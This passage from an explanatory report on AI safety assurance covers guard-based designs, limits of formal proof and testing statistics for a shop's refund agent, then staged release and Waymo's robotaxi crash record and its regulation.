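Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways round this problem. In the dependability approach, engineers place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler guards that they can verify. In the trustworthiness approach, they try to assure the learned part itself, through its training data, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as the ends of a spectrum and favour the dependability end.

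The case for guards is that engineers can understand a small program with one job almost completely. In a nuclear power station, for example, an ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system turns it off. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strict safety target, so engineers can be less demanding about the others. Engineers can also change the learned part of an AI system without weakening the guarantee, as long as the guard still covers everything that could go wrong.

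The case for assuring the learned part is that a guard can only check what it can detect. A car's guard usually detects pedestrians with the same kind of learned software as the part it checks, so it can miss the same ones. A guard that avoids learned software must use cruder information, such as a radar echo, and will sometimes brake hard for a cardboard box. Guards for language models can have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard against racial bias may need a learned component to infer a person's race if the data does not record it.

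Engineers might give the guard its own cameras and network. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two networks' miss rates, for example to conclude that if each misses a pedestrian 1 time in 10,000, both miss 1 time in 100 million. Some scenes are hard for any network. They doubt that any training set included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels by another car, as in the Cruise accident. Difficult scenes also don't seem to become much rarer as engineers collect more of them.

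Their preferred design for a car therefore has several layers. A learned driver does the ordinary driving, and a separate learned safety system catches many of its mistakes. The safety argument rests on a simple emergency guard beneath both, so the learned safety system only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Engineers could also build several simple guards, such as one that uses radar and braking in dense traffic and one that controls speed on open highways, and use a verified detector to choose between them.

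This plan is convincing, but it depends on simple guards that detect every serious danger, and cars don't have these yet. Where guards are impossible, engineers have to show as well as they can that the learned part is reliable. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) sets out an assurance case for this. It derives a safety target for the whole system, divides it among the parts, and states the claim about the learned part as a probability. It also says there is no definitive way yet to set those targets.

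Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing may be adequate when failures do little harm. For example, it may be adequate for the shop's limit of 1 wrongful refusal in 100 requests, because staff can reverse a refusal and a run of 300 random tests with no failures is practical.

### What formal proof can cover

A formal proof uses logic to show that a program has some property for every possible input, so Dijkstra's objection to testing does not apply to it. Formal proof works well for a guard written in ordinary code. The owner's engineers could try to prove that the payment program never sends money to any card except the one recorded for the selected order. AI can help with this. In a method Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a language model translates a written requirement into formal logic, a checking tool reports any errors, and the model tries again until the tool accepts the result.

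The proof shows only that the program satisfies the engineers' formal statement. If that statement requires payment to "the card on the order" and the shop's database lists the wrong card, the program will pay the wrong person and still satisfy the statement. The tool's approval does not show that the engineers' translation matches what the owner meant, so a person still has to read the translation.

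Proofs about neural networks are much more limited. According to the 2025 National Academies report, the most precise methods split a problem into cases, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of splits. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is high enough. For each neuron that could go either way, the proof may have to consider both possibilities, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Networks that process photographs or run chatbots have far more neurons. Researchers are trying to extend proofs from small pixel changes to changes in weather, using a second learned model of how fog or rain changes a picture. Such a proof would depend on whether the second model is accurate.

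No proof method can therefore show that the refund agent understands its customers, but a proof can guarantee a limit on the damage when the agent misunderstands one.

### A check on the payee

If a conventional program checks the payee before any money moves, the owner can test the agent and the check separately and multiply their failure rates. The check's rate has to be the one for payments that the agent got wrong:

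P(wrong payment) = P(agent proposes one) × P(check lets it through, given that the agent proposed it)

If the agent makes a wrong payment on at most 1 in 100 requests, and the check misses at most 1 in 100 wrong payments, the system meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. The owner can test the agent on random requests and test the check on wrong payments made up by staff. With a 2.5 per cent chance of error allowed for each, or 5 per cent in total, each must pass about 370 tests in a row. That is about 740 tests, instead of 30,000 for the whole system.

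The weak point is the condition "given that the agent proposed it". If the agent opens the wrong order, a check that compares the payee with the card on that order cannot catch the mistake. If a fifth of the agent's wrong payments happen this way, and the check stops 99 per cent of the rest, the system pays the wrong person on about 1 request in 480, roughly 21 times the limit. The 370 made-up payments will not reveal this unless they include a payment based on a wrongly opened order.

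Testing the check on the agent's own mistakes instead could take more requests than testing the whole system. If the agent proposes a wrong payment on 1 request in 100, the owner would need about 37,000 requests to collect 370 of these mistakes.

The alternative is to have customers log in and select the order themselves, so that the agent's mistakes cannot affect the check. The engineers can then prove that nothing the agent writes changes who gets the money, and they need the made-up payments only to confirm that they installed the program correctly. The agent and the check would still use the same shop records, so one wrong entry could cause errors in both. The owner should therefore compare a sample of the recorded cards with the payment company's own list.

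## Releasing in stages and counting failures in use

The owner can run the refund agent on 30,000 requests from the log, but the log can't show how customers will write once they know a machine is answering. Developers of driverless cars have a harder version of this problem. A fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare its death rate with that of human drivers, and no company can cover that distance on a closed track. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from real use. Developers can limit the harm by starting with a small release and expanding it only as the record of use grows.

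### Bootstrapping

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours covers the working life of every aircraft of one type, and most of those aircraft don't exist yet when the first one enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby use this fact in an argument they call bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so engineers might need confidence in just 100,000 hours, about what 11 aircraft would fly in constant use. If they have strong grounds to believe that a system has no faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as it already has. They therefore need only 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks.

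If the first 100,000 hours of use pass without a failure, they support releasing the system for the next million, and so on. It takes five tenfold steps to get from 10,000 hours to a billion. At each step, the number of people at risk stays in proportion to the evidence.

The tenfold multiplier depends on what engineers believed before testing, and conservative Bayesian inference shows how much. Let θ be their confidence that the system has no faults, and let s be the chance that a faulty system gets through one hour. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is:

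[θ + (1 − θ)s<sup>n+m</sup>] / [θ + (1 − θ)s<sup>n</sup>]

A cautious engineer uses the value of s that gives the lowest result. The table gives this result for a further period ten times as long as the test.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Lowest chance that the longer stretch is free of failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

In the first row, the test raised the engineers' confidence by only about one point. The test is still worth running, because a system that fails often will probably fail during the test, before anyone depends on it.

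Few engineers can justify the first row for a learned system, because they can't trace why it behaves as it does. Peter Bishop and colleagues have adapted bootstrapping to driverless cars. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their method ties each stage of release to a lower bound on the chance that the car will get through a limited future period without a failure. The method still requires an initial belief about the car.

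Bootstrapping also assumes that the next period resembles the last, but a robotaxi company usually expands by entering new cities, and it updates its software as it goes. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), engineers start 80 per cent confident in a car and 90 per cent confident that a new area is no harder for it than the old one. After 200 clean test scenarios in the new area, their confidence reaches 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and more would add very little, because the doubt about the new area remains.

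### Releasing the refund agent

The shop can release its agent in three stages. In the first, the agent decides 1,000 real requests, and a member of staff must approve each decision before it takes effect. The approvals take about 33 hours at two minutes each. In the second, the agent handles 10,000 requests on its own, and the shop holds every payment for a day so that it can cancel mistakes. The owner should pick these requests at random from a whole month's traffic, so that the agent's results can be compared fairly with those of staff, who handle the other 90,000 under the same conditions. In the third, the agent takes all 100,000 requests a month.

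| Stage | Limit on wrong payments if none occur | Pause the agent after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, staff approve each one | 1 in 330 | 1 wrong payment or 16 wrongful refusals |
| 10,000 requests, payments wait a day | 1 in 3,300 | 2 wrong payments |
| 100,000 requests a month | 1 in 33,000 after one month | 3 wrong payments in a day |

The first stage is far too small to show that the agent meets the shop's limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000. It is meant to show whether real requests differ from the logged ones, while staff can still catch every mistake. It is a better test of wrongful refusals, which have a limit of 1 in 100. An agent at that limit would wrongly refuse 16 or more of the 1,000 only about 5 per cent of the time.

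A pause doesn't prove that the agent is bad. An agent exactly at the limit for wrong payments would make two or more in the second stage about 26 per cent of the time, while one with a tenth of that error rate would do so about 0.5 per cent of the time. The rule can be this strict because a false alarm only creates some extra staff work. Pausing early on bad results doesn't inflate confidence in the agent, but moving to the next stage early on good results does.

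If the first two stages pass without a wrong payment, the agent needs another 19,000 requests without one, or just under six days at full volume, before real traffic alone supports the limit. The owner should wait longer than that before counting, because the shop often learns of a wrong payment when the rightful customer complains that the money hasn't arrived. If that usually takes two weeks, the count for the latest two weeks will be too low.

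### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis provide the fullest public record of a learned system in use. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries over the same distance in the same places, while its cars had about 183, or 82 per cent fewer. Its cars had 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 95 per cent. Three is a small count, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent.

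The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without that last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters, instead of 82 per cent.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the comparison in another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have or might have reported only 22 per cent. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28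 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but did slightly worse than them in Austin, where the sample was small. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which explains part of the fall in injuries but not the fall in crashes. The study used mileage that Waymo itself published, but two ways of handling unreported crashes gave almost the same reduction in injuries, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the method.

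Both comparisons can miss harm that a car causes without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that other vehicles had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they had mostly stopped in a bad place. In October 2025, one stopped in the right-hand lane of a freeway just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo leaves crashes like this out of its comparison because nothing hit its car. Police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to Waymo and human drivers, but it favours a driver whose typical mistake is to stop in the way. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that crash counts miss cars that pass school buses or block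 emergency vehicles.

### Why the miles do not settle the question of deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that, but its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. That September, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the path of another car and died. With two deaths, the same formula gives about 578 million miles. A third death, which CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports from Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the period and the five areas that Waymo's miles cover.

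Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes, but an analyst can't just exclude them, because the human death rate includes crashes in which a driver who wasn't at fault was hit by someone else. A fair comparison would exclude those human crashes too, which would lower the human rate and raise the number of miles required.

The human rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock used deaths on all American roads, about three in 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted every vehicle in a fatal crash on city streets in four of Waymo's areas, and found 4,895 in about 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were as safe as human drivers, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer. This is encouraging, but it falls just short of 95 per cent confidence,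 and one more fatal crash would have left it far short. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

The 271.3 million miles also span many versions of Waymo's software, and more than a third of them date from the first half of 2026. Waymo pools all the versions because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version Waymo will install next month, since an update can make the cars drive worse. The comparison covers only city streets, mostly in mild weather, so it can't show how the cars perform on freeways or in snow.

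Koopman made several of these points in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving only 50,000 rides a week. He estimated that at that pace Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver, even on the "wildly favorable" assumption that no update ever added a defect. Waymo's growth has since shortened that time, but a death has already occurred. He also objects to the benchmark, which includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. In a later reply to a reader, he called Waymo's claims overstated and predicted that the public would judge robotaxis one incident at a time, whatever the totals showed.

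Waymo answers that comparing its cars with all human drivers measures the change from the traffic cities have now. It also says that it uses the crash record to check whether its decisions that the cars were "safe enough" were sound, not to make those decisions. It makes them before each release, using an assurance case and its own approval rules. On deaths, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

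Journalists have argued over the same record. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answered that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that companies must report every serious incident and that anyone can download the data. Much of the disagreement disappears when the claim is specific. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but the evidence about deaths is still thin, and Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe.

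### The case for releasing early

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published *The Enemy of Good*, which compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, releasing early saved more lives. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't hold its cars back until they are perfect.

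About 35,000 people a year die on American roads. If cars that are 10 per cent safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 350 lives a year, or 3,500 in ten years. If cars that are 90 per cent safer drove half of all miles, they would save 15,750 lives in a single year. Early release is therefore worthwhile mainly if it brings the much safer cars sooner, for example because developers learn from the miles driven. If it instead provokes a backlash that delays those cars by a year, the lives lost to the delay would be more than four times the number saved in the first ten years.

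Such a backlash is a real risk. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the companies' driverless programmes. This risk is a strong reason to release in small stages, but it does little to justify waiting until nobody can object. Waymo's cars also have an injury rate much more than 10 per cent below that of human drivers, so each year of delay would do more harm than in the first example.

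Another objection is that the pedestrians around a robotaxi, unlike its passengers, have not consented to take part in a test. Marni Von Wilpert, a San Diego city councillor, told the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that the city "didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming". The council has asked California for a say in when and how companies deploy them, a power that now belongs to a state commission. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) describes an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who has compared Waymo's results to those of a medical trial stopped early because the treatment plainly works. The comparison supports releasing a car that has done well, but patients in a trial have consented, and its organizers set the stopping rules before it starts. A city could come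 closer to that standard by publishing its conditions before the first car arrives.

Copies of one system can also fail together, and a good average from a small fleet may not reveal this. In April 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymos drove into the same construction zone in November. A thousand cars that spend an hour in the same storm provide much less evidence than one car that spends a thousand hours in different conditions. Doubling a fleet therefore doubles its miles but not necessarily the evidence, and it also doubles the number of cars that one bad update can stop. Installing each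 update on a few cars first limits that damage.

### Watching for change

After release, the owner of the refund agent has to notice when real use drifts from the tests. A program can count the requests of each kind every day. Gifts made up 1 per cent of requests in the operational profile, or about 33 a day. If they rise to 5 per cent after Christmas, the count will jump to about 167, and the owner will see the shift on the first day.

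Such counts can't show that the agent has become worse at requests of a familiar kind, for example after the vendor changes the model. To detect that, staff can judge a sample of 1,000 decisions a month. They should find about six wrongful refusals at the failure rates in the profile, and about 22 after the rise in gifts. The sample has to be random, because if staff check only the refusals that customers dispute, they will miss the customers who gave up.

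Car companies also have to report incidents to the regulator. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). In response, the agency opened an evaluation of every car running the same system, about 3,067 in total, which is the right response when copies share their faults.

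The reports are much less useful for calculating failure rates. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates as new records and several often report the same crash. Companies also black out parts of the descriptions. The regulator doesn't require them to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

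A change in the reporting rules can also look like a change in how often the cars crash. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes had fallen from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many very minor incidents, so part of that fall may reflect the new threshold. The shop would be misled in the same way if it compared complaints before and after moving its complaint form to a page that customers struggle to find.

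### Withdrawing approval

Monitoring protects people only if someone can stop the system. Regulators can withdraw approval for just part of a system's operational design domain, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets. The state acted on one kind of failure in a setting that the city-street record does not cover, and it did not need to decide whether the cars were safer than people overall.

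Waymo had expanded in steps. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, robotaxi service on California freeways began in November 2025. Waymo extended it to more of the state in August 2026, soon after service restarted following the June recall. By early November, cars were entering closed lanes again. Pausing in May was the right use of a staged release, but Waymo then widened the service before it had a long enough record to show that the repair worked.

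Before the first stage begins, the owner of the refund agent should therefore write down when to restart it as well as when to pause it. If the vendor changes the agent to fix a wrong payment, the shop has a new version, so it should go back to 1,000 requests under review instead of returning to full volume.
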